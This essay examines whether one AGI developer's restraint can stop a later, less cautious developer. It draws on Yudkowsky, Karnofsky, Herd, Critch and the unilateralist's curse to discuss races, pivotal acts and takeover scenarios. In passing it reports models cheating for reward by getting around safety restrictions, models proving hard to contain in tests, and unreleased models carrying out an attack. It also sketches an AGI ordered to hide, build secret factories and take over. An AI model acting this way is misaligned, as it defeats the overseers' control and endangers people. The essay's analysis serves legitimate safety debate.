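# Why one developer's restraint may not stop a later developer from building a decisive AGI

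## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build one. Some of their staff think AGI could be so dangerous that the first developer able to build it should hold back, either by not building it or by not using all of its power. This restraint may not protect anyone, because another developer may become able to build AGI a few months or years later and not hold back.

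A milder version of this problem has already come up. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. She reported that many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had proved hard or even impossible to contain in tests. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. The case is milder because none of these systems was yet better than people in virtually every field. To extend it, suppose a laboratory judges its system too dangerous to use and locks it away while a rival is eight months behind. Eight months later the rival has a similar system, and its managers are in more of a hurry, or think the risk overblown, or have a use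 in mind that the first laboratory would never have agreed to. The question is what the first laboratory's caution has achieved.

### The argument in five steps

The worry behind the example breaks down into four claims and a conclusion.

1. The ability to build AGI spreads. What one developer can do, others will be able to do later.
2. Restraint binds only the actor that practises it.
3. Some later developer will be less cautious than the first, or will have other goals.
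4. That developer's AGI could act decisively: it could take control of events, or cause a change that others can neither block nor undo.
5. So the outcome depends on whether something stops or withstands that developer.

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives a well-known version of this concern, in which AI systems escape human control. In the version in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway* (Herd, 2024), control works well enough, and the danger comes from the people giving the orders.

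If the four claims are true, the first developer's good behaviour does not guarantee that no later developer will build a decisive AGI. It does not follow that the first developer should build AGI or use it against rivals, or that disaster is coming. A treaty or a shortage of chips might stop the later developer, or good defences might hold. Herd ends up hoping that the first people to hold an AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI development and use their AGI to enforce it.

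Much of the support for the third claim comes from the number of later developers. If each of ten later developers had a one in ten chance of being reckless, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one reckless developer would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real developers hire each other's staff and answer to some of the same regulators, so the chances are not independent, which probably lowers the figure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may then determine the outcome. This is called the unilateralist's curse. The paper also cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That count is old, and many groups that call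 their work AGI research could never pay for a leading model, so it is better evidence of widespread ambition than of widespread ability.

### The systems and their builders

An AGI could do the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a patent lawyer. Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent people, while others require it to match only skilled ones. They also note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. The choice of definition matters little here, because a system could be an AGI by anyone's definition and still be unable to take over anything. In that case the fourth claim would be false and the argument would fail.

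*Superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. For now it is only a theoretical possibility. The usual account of how it could arrive quickly is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems that improve AI cause rapid growth in AI capability. For example, a model writes better training code, which produces a better model, which writes even better code. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in AI engineers' heavy reliance on coding agents.

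The *first developer* is whichever actor first reaches a given level of AI capability, and a *later developer* is any actor that reaches it afterwards. The *lead* is the time between the first developer's arrival and the next one's. If one company reaches that level in January and another in July, the lead is six months. How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. At an ordinary pace, the second company might be one generation of models behind. During an intelligence explosion, it might be so far behind that reaching that level no longer helps it, and a later developer would then matter only if the first one let it catch up.

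*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, for example a data centre full of specialised chips. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. Since chips and power stations are large, expensive and easy to count, a shortage of compute is one of the few things that might limit how many developers can build a decisive AGI. But Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware.

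An *open-weight model*, such as one of Meta's Llama models, is an AI model whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The developer cannot recall the parameters after publishing them, even if it later regrets the release.

### Two ways to hold back

*Restraint* means choosing not to build a system one could build, or building it and not using its full power. The employees who want to stop training new models are asking their companies not to build. Others want to keep the models in-house, which is a weaker restraint than it sounds because a company that withholds a model from customers may still use it for its own research, including research on the next model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For example, unreleased models carried out the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers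 share AI models.

A developer might also use its AGI for almost everything except acting against rival projects. Herd expects the first AGI developers to behave roughly like this, since shutting down everyone else's work would take unusual nerve and could escalate to nuclear war.

The two kinds of restraint leave a developer in different positions when another developer comes along. A developer that never built the system has nothing comparable to respond with, while one that built it and set it aside may be able to use it in defense. That depends on why the developer held back. If its engineers could not control the system, they can hardly use it to defend other people. If they could control it but held back for moral reasons or on legal advice, they can still use it. Thieves might also copy a stored system and be less careful with it than its owners were.

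People in the industry seem largely to accept that one developer's restraint does not restrain the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

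More recent proposals call for limits that all developers keep. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's internal record of how well its models predict text, with lower scores being better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that publishing the figures would help competitors see where the company stood. He wants developers to agree on scores that none of them will go below until they can monitor AI behaviour better. OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model, and he expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

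Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, so a naive token-for-token comparison would place Anthropic's models much nearer to any fixed limit. The larger doubt is whether rival laboratories and the developers of open-weight models would accept a cap at all, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* leaves open. If most developers kept to a limit and one ignored it, the original problem would return, except that a group of developers would be holding back instead of one.

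### Two ways a later developer could do harm

A careless developer could lose control of a *misaligned* AGI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Small examples of misalignment are common. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and Mills reports that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating for the reward, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Nobody at a careless company wants a catastrophe, but its engineers have misjudged what they built or skipped the work needed to understand it.

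A deliberate developer can keep control of its system. It has an *order-following AGI*, one that reliably does whatever its operators want, whether they ask it to work on a vaccine or on disabling another country's power grid. Herd thinks the first AGIs will probably be of this kind, partly because the people in charge of AGI projects like power. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he calls instruction-following the main target that developers now aim at in practice. Developers of such an AGI don't have to settle ethics before they launch it, and it stops when told to. But Herd concedes in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that instruction-following worsens power struggles between people.

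These two dangers call for different remedies. Better techniques for making an AGI do what its developers intend reduce the risk of a careless accident, but they do nothing to stop a would-be conqueror, who also wants an obedient AGI. An AGI with good values of its own might refuse his orders. However, a reader who replied to Herd pointed out that anyone can easily modify today's open models so that they simply obey, with little loss of ability.

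### What acting decisively would take

The strongest form of decisive action depends on a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is enough superiority over all rivals to impose one's will on them. A state might have one if its AI could find and destroy all of an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report this fear, along with the political scientist James Fearon's reply that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

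The fourth claim can be true without anyone dominating the world. A small group that used an AGI to design and release a new pathogen would do irreversible harm, even though it could not govern anyone afterwards. Destruction requires a smaller lead than domination does, so evidence that a lead seldom turns into domination would count against only part of the claim.

A first developer could act decisively too. A *pivotal act* is a single large action, taken with a powerful AI, that prevents others from building an AI that causes catastrophe. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he says he does not advocate it. Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that even planning such acts harms the institutions that plan them.

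How easily a later developer could do lasting damage depends heavily on the *offence-defence balance*, or how hard it is to attack compared with defending. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, since a country can do little about an incoming strike except threaten to retaliate. As a rough test, Tyre argues in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* that stopping later AGIs in advance becomes necessary if two conditions hold. The first is that there is some way of fighting in which attack beats defence, or in which a small edge in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in equipment. The second is that the means of fighting this way are cheap or easy to hide. Nuclear weapons don't meet the second condition because they need scarce uranium and a long, difficult programme, so only about nine countries have them.

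Tyre suspects that AGI will pass, because an attacker needs only one weak front and gets to choose it. A reader objected that Russia could also choose its front and still did not overrun Ukraine. Tyre tentatively answers that Russia wanted to conquer the country, not annihilate it, but he admits that he is unsure what to make of the point. The objection seems to weaken his argument somewhat, because choosing a front helps only if at least one is weak.

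If nobody acts decisively, the result may be a *multipolar outcome*, in which several AGI systems or their owners hold power and none controls the rest. For example, five governments might each have an AGI. Herd thinks a handful of owners might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely.

### With or without a race

Much of the writing on this subject assumes a race, usually between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that one is under way. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. The American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

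If they are right, haste is less of a worry, but a second developer can still appear. In a race, the second developer is close behind and has reason to cut corners. In a slow advance that nobody coordinates, the second may be years behind and one of many by then. *The Dangers of AGI* argues that delay may help safety research but also increase the number of parties to any agreement. It offers the guess that five more years of hardware improvements could be enough to run a model of the class of Anthropic's Mythos on a laptop. Delay helps if somebody uses the time to prepare, but otherwise it mostly changes who the later developer is.

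### The kinds of evidence

No AGI race has finished, so all the evidence is indirect, and different kinds bear on different parts of the argument. Measurements of how long followers take to match the leading models bear on whether the ability to build AGI spreads. How rivals acted while an AI developer paused or withheld a model is the nearest thing to a test of whether one developer's restraint holds back others. Mathematical models of races bear on whether a less cautious developer will appear. Researchers use them to estimate how much safety a competitor would give up for a better chance of winning, though the assumptions may not fit real companies. The evidence on whether a later AGI could act decisively comes from historical cases of states with a large technological lead, war games, and experiments on groups of AI agents, all of which are distant stand-ins for a system nobody has built.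 The history of attempts to stop the spread of nuclear and other weapons bears on whether anything could stop a later builder of AGI.

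## Why a cautious first developer may not be enough

*AGI Ruin* contains the best-known written argument that one developer's caution cannot protect the world. In item 4, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, followed by progressively weaker actors with smaller shares of the world's compute. If all the powerful actors refused to build AGI, he argues, they would only delay the deadline. He thinks removing it would require both hardware and software progress to stop completely worldwide.

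In item 5, Yudkowsky argues that the first developer can't solve the problem by building a weaker system. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop Facebook AI Research from catching up and destroying the world six months later. Facebook was his example, in 2022, of a large company whose AI leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. He concludes that the first developer needs a system strong enough for a pivotal act.

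The general direction of this argument is hard to dispute, since chips get cheaper and ideas spread, but the numbers are much less certain. Yudkowsky does not derive his figure of five actors in two years, and elsewhere in the same list he puts the gap at six months, a year, or three years. The difference matters because governments might negotiate and start to enforce a treaty in three years, but could barely arrange a summit in six months.

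Delay may also be worth more than the phrase "only delays" suggests. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, thinks that people who worry about AI tend to treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all. Yudkowsky, however, thinks developers must get *alignment* (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) right on their first attempt with a dangerous system, and that this would be terribly hard even with unlimited time. Someone who finds alignment less hopeless than he does should value delay more.

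### Containing the incautious

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, calls the first developer's predicament the *deployment problem*. A company is about to have an extremely powerful AI system and cannot be sure that it is safe. The company may cause a catastrophe if it hurries, but someone less careful may get there first if it doesn't. Even if it builds a system that is both powerful and safe, other people can still build dangerous ones. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which any mine is big enough to endanger every racer.

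Karnofsky divides developers into the cautious and the incautious. He hopes that the cautious ones, taken together, will always have enough power to stop the others from deploying misaligned systems, or to stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. This is a better standard than the first developer's good behaviour, because it concerns the relative strength of the two groups and has to hold for years. Karnofsky therefore opposes abstaining from AI development altogether, because if cautious people leave, the incautious will probably end up with the stronger systems.

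He wants cautious actors to do six kinds of thing:

- alignment research;
- threat assessment, which means measuring how dangerous AI systems are and showing the results to others;
- avoiding races, by making deals with competitors or even merging with them;
- selective information sharing, which means spreading safety techniques widely while keeping dangerous details, and above all the models' parameters, away from reckless developers and thieves;
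- global monitoring, mostly by states, to find dangerous projects and stop them;
- defensive deployment, which means putting safe systems to work quickly, for example on finding and patching security holes before an attacker's AI finds them.

Of the six measures, only defensive deployment strictly requires a company to have its own powerful system. A company that had abstained from building one could still study other companies' models and lobby for monitoring, though it would have less to offer in a deal. Karnofsky expects AI systems to help with the other five measures too. So his case against abstaining depends a lot on how well AI works as a defence against AI.

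Karnofsky also admits that a developer will find it easy to believe that its own systems are the safe ones and that it should therefore go ahead. An easy solution to the technical problem would not remove the danger either. Even if a safe system took only 10% more effort than a dangerous one, he worries that, with enough developers in the field, some would skip the extra work.

### If the engineers succeed

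Karnofsky's minefield is about AI systems that escape control. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway*, Herd considers what could happen if control succeeds and the first owners leave rival projects alone. In this scenario, more groups build AGIs that follow orders and can improve themselves. Eventually someone tells an AGI to hide, make itself smarter and take over. It could set up factories in secret, underground if necessary, and keep inventing weapons until it had one that would work. Surprise attacks are easier to carry out than to stop, so whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players.

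The people most likely to attack first are also those whose victory would be worst, because a decent AGI owner would not start by ordering a hidden robot army and would hesitate longer than a selfish one before causing mass destruction.

One commenter found a tension in this. If the first attack wins, the first developer could make that attack itself and prevent all later ones, so a pivotal act must be feasible. If a pivotal act is too hard, no attacker can keep its victory either, because somebody will build a new AGI and displace it. Herd replied that an act can be possible but bloody and dangerous, so decent owners put it off and others do not. This reply resolves the tension but changes the explanation, because it implies that the first developers could have stopped the later ones and held back out of scruples or fear.

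Herd originally expected the first owners of AGI to hold back. After more discussion, he came to think the danger was so obvious that they will probably try to stop everyone else before self-improving AGI spreads, even if the attempt is risky. If he is right, the first developer's restraint will not last long enough to matter much. But this is a guess about how a few powerful people will react to an argument, and the possibility of nuclear war, which he had earlier thought might deter them, remains. The secret factories are also a guess. They would need power, materials and chips, and other people's AGIs might be looking for them.

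### The most optimistic judge decides

A later developer can do harm without being malicious or careless, because of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a certain step alone, and each judges independently whether it is a good idea. Let V be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each person estimates the value as V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, then one person takes a harmful step with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N people does so with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

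Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is about 58%. The group goes wrong because the most optimistic estimate decides whether anyone goes ahead, even though nobody in the model is biased or selfish. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

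The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in roughly this position. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. His silence could not have kept the secret for long, since others were finding the same thing. But he broke his silence because he overestimated a rival's progress, and AI developers are prone to the same mistake.

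Bostrom and colleagues advise each actor to set a higher threshold for acting on an idea when more people could act on it. In one version of their model, where the idea's true value is as likely to be positive as negative, the best rule for two actors is to go ahead only if their estimate of that value exceeds 0.54. For four actors, the threshold rises to 1. By this rule, an AGI developer with many capable rivals has reason to be more hesitant, whereas AI companies tend to draw nearly the opposite lesson from having rivals. But the rule works as calculated only if everyone follows it. A developer that raises its threshold alone reduces only its own risk of error, and its rivals could still go ahead by mistake.

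The actors could also share what they know, or take a vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975. But the curse can also undermine agreements. If a moratorium works only when every developer joins, the developer that thinks least of it can block it by refusing.

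People disagree about how often the curse does real damage. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their view, because mavericks who defied their peers brought about much progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, might have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on that concession.

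A more useful objection, from Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), is that institutions often catch the mistake. A chemist with a promising malaria drug can pass it along despite possible side effects, because the later stages of testing exist to find them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where society lacks such protection, namely with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thinks future AI fits all three descriptions, so his objection does little to reduce the worry about AGI.

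### Five builders

Suppose five developers each build an AGI, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one developer abstains, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Abstaining eliminates that developer's 10% risk but lowers the total by only about seven points, because in some of the cases where it would have caused a catastrophe, another developer would have caused one anyway.

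Seven points matter when the catastrophe might kill everyone, but they fall far short of safety. All the inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| What changes | Risk if all five build | Risk if one abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: five independent risks of 10% | 41% | 34% |
| About half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw that all five share | 28% | 23% |
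| All of the risk comes from a shared flaw | 10% | 10% |
| The abstainer's own risk is 2%, and the others' is 12% each | 41% | 40% |
| The abstainer persuades a second developer to stop | 41% | 27% |
| The pause gives the other four time to halve their risk | 41% | 19% |
| The other four hurry, and their risk rises to 13% each | 41% | 43% |
| The fifth developer's AGI, if it works safely, halves the risk from each of the others | 27% | 34% |

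Shared flaws are plausible because the leading companies train their models in similar ways. If one hidden fault would ruin all five systems, building only four of them would not reduce the risk. Finding the fault and telling everyone about it would reduce the risk greatly, so a developer that pauses to look for such faults may do more good than these figures suggest.

The row with the 2% risk is closest to what pessimists have in mind. A developer that abstains out of caution would probably have been careful anyway, so its departure removes the least dangerous project and hardly changes the total risk.

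The total risk depends most on how the other developers respond. If the pause gives them time to halve their risk, the total falls by more than half. If it makes them hurry, abstaining raises the total once each developer's risk rises a little above 12%. The last row is a simplified version of Karnofsky's case for defensive deployment, in which abstaining makes the world less safe because it removes a defender. It assumes that the defender's AGI arrives in time and that a safe AGI can halve the danger from the others, which nobody knows.

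### Do followers need someone to follow?

A leader's pause would slow its rivals if they depend on its discoveries. Yudkowsky's fourth item relies partly on published algorithms, which developers can choose not to publish. Grace lists withholding useful research among the ways one laboratory can slow others. She points out that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged something similar to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. A leader that stops making discoveries goes further, because it has no new ones to leak. How long this would delay rivals depends on how quickly they catch up now and how much of that speed comes from copying.

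A developer that never builds the system leaves others unsure whether it can be done, whereas one that builds it, demonstrates it and then locks it away shows rivals that it is possible and roughly what to aim for. Karnofsky worries that news of impressive abilities will spur on incautious developers.

A later developer must also want to build AGI. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is some evidence that economic pressure doesn't always get even a very valuable idea developed right away, but it is weak evidence about AGI, which several rich companies are already trying to build.

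### "Someone else will do it"

If five developers each build an AGI because the other four are going to, each is right about the others, and together they cause the outcome they all use as their excuse. Grace sees an opportunity in this. If the United States would restrain its AI companies as long as China didn't rush ahead, China could propose that both slow down and expect the Americans to agree. She thinks people miss such openings because they plan only for their own side. Time noted that when people worry about what will happen if "we" don't sprint, "we" usually means researchers in the West, or even at a single company.

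She also doubts that hurrying is in the developers' own interest. In her simple games, a player may do best to race, to match the other player or to stay out, depending on how likely the technology is to kill everyone. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares developers to cities that each haul a huge wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can do the same. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and the fact that other cities are hauling theirs in doesn't show that doing so is wise. Yet developers use their rivals' haste to justify imposing great risks on other people and not even trying to talk those rivals out of racing.

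This is a good answer to the argument that we should build AGI because others will, but a weaker answer to the prediction that others will build it. If a single AGI could overpower everyone, one developer foolish enough to build it would be enough to cause disaster, however cautious the rest are.

Grace also has reasons to question the prediction. Many countries have largely left human cloning and the genetic modification of people alone, without an explicit agreement between them. Someone in China did edit the genes of babies, and went to prison for it. That case offers limited reassurance, because the norm failed to stop the one person who was determined to go ahead. The norm survived because the harm he could do was limited and the authorities were still there to punish him. A misaligned AGI might not leave anyone able to punish its makers.

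Her favourite example of coordination is that hardly anybody eats sand. No treaty forbids it, but people know it would be bad for them. If AGI would probably kill whoever built it, spreading that knowledge might be enough to stop most builders. The example applies best to misaligned AGI. It does not fit AGI that follows orders, because a would-be conqueror with an obedient AGI has good reason to expect to benefit personally.

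Karnofsky thinks the trouble is more basic. In July 2025, on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he could not understand why people see the AI race as a failure to coordinate. He compared it to fighting off a pack of tigers in the wilderness, which is not defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Many developers, he said, do not want to slow down because they don't believe in the risks, don't care about them, or would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He said that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to hire ambitious people. Even if everyone who shares his fears left AI development, he expected progress to slow only slightly, and he thought the overall effect would be bad.

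The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that some leaders of AI companies might be more worried than they let on. Karnofsky doubted it, and said he would be embarrassed if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the people building AI in China turned out to secretly want to slow down. He is well placed to know what people in the industry say in private. But he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, as he points out, so it is convenient for him to conclude that a cautious company should stay in the race. He was also speaking before Pachocki called for common limits. That call suggests that at least some people at the leading companies would slow down if the others did.

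Both views could be partly right. Suppose three of five developers would stop if the others did, and two would not stop for anyone. An agreement among the three would remove much of the haste but still leave two builders, who carry a total risk of 19% in the simple calculation above. Karnofsky does not think cautious companies can deal with the rest of the risk by themselves. He told 80,000 Hours that making it really low would take government rules that every developer has to follow.

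## Using a first AGI to stop all others: the dispute over pivotal acts

Governments could make rules to restrain developers who will not stop. The first developer to build AGI could also use it to stop them. If that worked, other developers' caution would no longer matter, because none of them could build anything dangerous. People who worry about AGI have argued for years over whether a developer should attempt, or even plan, such a pivotal act.

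### From "pivotal event" to "pivotal act"

The older term, *pivotal event*, covered good events as well as disasters. According to Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, researchers often found they had no short name for the good events alone. By late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely. They now call the disasters existential catastrophes.

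Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It also warns against stretching the term, which researchers have an incentive to do. Someone with a grant to prevent human extinction might prefer to write about self-driving lorries and unemployment because they know they can finish that paper. They could then justify it by arguing that unemployment makes countries more hostile and an AI arms race harder to prevent. By Arbital's standard, even curing cancer is not pivotal, since it would not reduce the danger from AI.

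Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. Red aces represent good superintelligences, and black aces represent fatal ones. A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although that improvement would be welcome.

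By this definition, a pivotal act does not have to stop anyone. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 27 years to work on alignment for each ordinary day. Rival developers carry on as before but cannot keep up with the copies.

Most people use the term more narrowly, usually to mean shutting down all other AGI projects, by force if necessary, and most of the dispute is about that. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests that most people picked the term up from context without reading the definition. It dates the term's spread to 2020 and to a series of conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, released in 2021.

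### Why "burn all GPUs"

Item 6 of *AGI Ruin* argues that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it to do something large enough to stop half a dozen other would-be builders from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky uses the example of burning all GPUs to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks it would be a poor plan, because tiny machines would have to hunt for GPUs all over the world, and making an AI do that safely would be needlessly difficult.

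He does not name the act he would choose. He says every known candidate lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can propose without causing outrage. He uses burning all GPUs as an example because it lets him discuss the scale of the problem and truthfully deny that he wants to do it. He calls it a mild overestimate of what is needed. He tests other people's alignment ideas by asking how they would help someone align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many ideas fail because they apply only to systems too weak for the job, or because they would not make such a powerful system safe.

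Yudkowsky does not defend the word "mild". If the easiest pivotal act were far easier than burning all GPUs, a much weaker AI might be able to perform it, and readers cannot check this without knowing what the act is. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* said he had never heard of a workable candidate. He allowed that MIRI might be keeping one secret for good reasons, but as an outsider he also had to allow for self-delusion.

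### No weak pivotal act

In item 7, Yudkowsky says that a developer could not stop all its rivals with an AI too weak to be dangerous. The developer cannot stop them today, because they don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as it is. So its AI would have to do things that the developer could not work out how to do itself. An AI that capable could do enormous harm if its goals were wrong. In item 9, he compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the design features that prevent it. Arbital's example of the opposite extreme is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is perfectly safe but can't save the world.

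Training makes the problem worse. Developers usually teach an AI a difficult skill by letting it fail many times. According to item 11, they couldn't let it fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would therefore have to learn in safe conditions and then succeed in very different ones.

One objection to this argument is that an AI can surpass people at a task without being dangerous. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does something no person can do, but it could not seize power. A similarly narrow tool might be enough for some pivotal act. Yudkowsky answers in item 8 that useful abilities carry over to other tasks, just as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. AlphaFold shows that this is not true of every ability. But stopping every AI project in the world means dealing with people who hide,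 lie and fight back, and it is hard to see how a narrow tool could do that.

His claim is therefore convincing for an act that rivals and governments oppose, but much less so if they cooperate. A government that wanted to monitor its own data centres could do most of it with inspectors, electricity bills and simple software. When Yudkowsky says that we can't solve the problem now, part of the reason is that other people don't agree to the solution, and they may change their minds. His other evidence is that people have looked for weak pivotal acts and found none. A failed search by a small group of AI researchers is some reason to think that no clever trick exists, but a weaker reason to think that no slow political solution exists.

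If the act does need a powerful system, the developer must be able to trust that system. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes industry insiders who say that no laboratory has solved alignment and that no one yet has a plan for solving it for superintelligence. A developer that attempted a pivotal act under those conditions would put the world at risk by relying on a system whose goals it could not vouch for.

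### How long the others must stay stopped

The effect of a pivotal act does not have to be permanent. One of Arbital's candidates is to prevent all hostile superintelligences, in the best case only temporarily. The value of a temporary halt depends on what people accomplish during it. Burning the GPUs might save everyone if the world needed five years to rebuild its chip factories and alignment needed three more years of work. If alignment needed thirty, the race would resume before that work was done, and the competitors would be angrier.

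One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked what the team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs, since every government on Earth would treat it as an enemy and countries would build new chip factories. Another agreed that melting GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. He suggested nanomachines that destroy GPUs, are very hard to get rid of and otherwise do almost nothing, or propaganda good enough that governments never object. The first commenter replied that people would find a way around the machines' definition of a GPU. He thought that any real pivotal act would require the team to become a world government, and that an AI able to do that safely might be little easier to build than one with fully good values. That would defeat the purpose, since a pivotal act was supposed to require only a more limited kind of alignment.

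I find no good answer to him in the thread, and the economics support him. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. Destroying the chips would ruin many people, who would want the chips back. Whoever destroyed them would have to monitor factories and data centres for years. A treaty would need the same kind of monitoring, but the inspected countries would at least have agreed to it.

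Uploading the fifty researchers avoids this problem because nobody has to stop their rivals. But no one can upload a brain, and an AI able to invent the technology would be the kind of system that Yudkowsky says is not weak enough for that alone to make it safe.

### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with proponents of pivotal acts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world allows other projects to keep running, one of them probably will. But he disagrees that the first developer should build weapons to destroy its competitors' hardware. He says a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

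Critch also thinks that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before the act itself. Suppose a company plans to hack its competitors, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, run media campaigns to get them closed down, or threaten them until they give up. It has to hire people who can tolerate such plans. Critch expects these people to distrust other institutions, and those institutions to avoid working with the company as a result. As the team grows, its members will begin to distrust each other too, and a new employee with ordinary opinions may look like a possible traitor. If the company does get a powerful AGI, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves, and may act rashly.

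Competitors will also hear of the plan, because staff change jobs and talk. Their employees may fear that an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt them, and they will have more reason to get to AGI first. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether an employee willing to break into other people's property for the greater good might leave with a thumb drive and use the AGI against the company.

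There is little experience against which to test these predictions. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured such acts, but he noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to. The prediction about competitors' reactions matters most here because, if Critch is right, a first developer that plans to stop later ones will make them less careful in the meantime.

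One commenter objected that Critch listed the harms of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of the alternative. He thought it would be far harder to get all the major governments to carry out an effective plan together. Even allowing for how others would react, he thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by multiple orders of magnitude. Critch replied that nobody can judge the act apart from the years of intention that lead up to it. The commenter was right to ask for a comparison, but he did not justify his own estimate.

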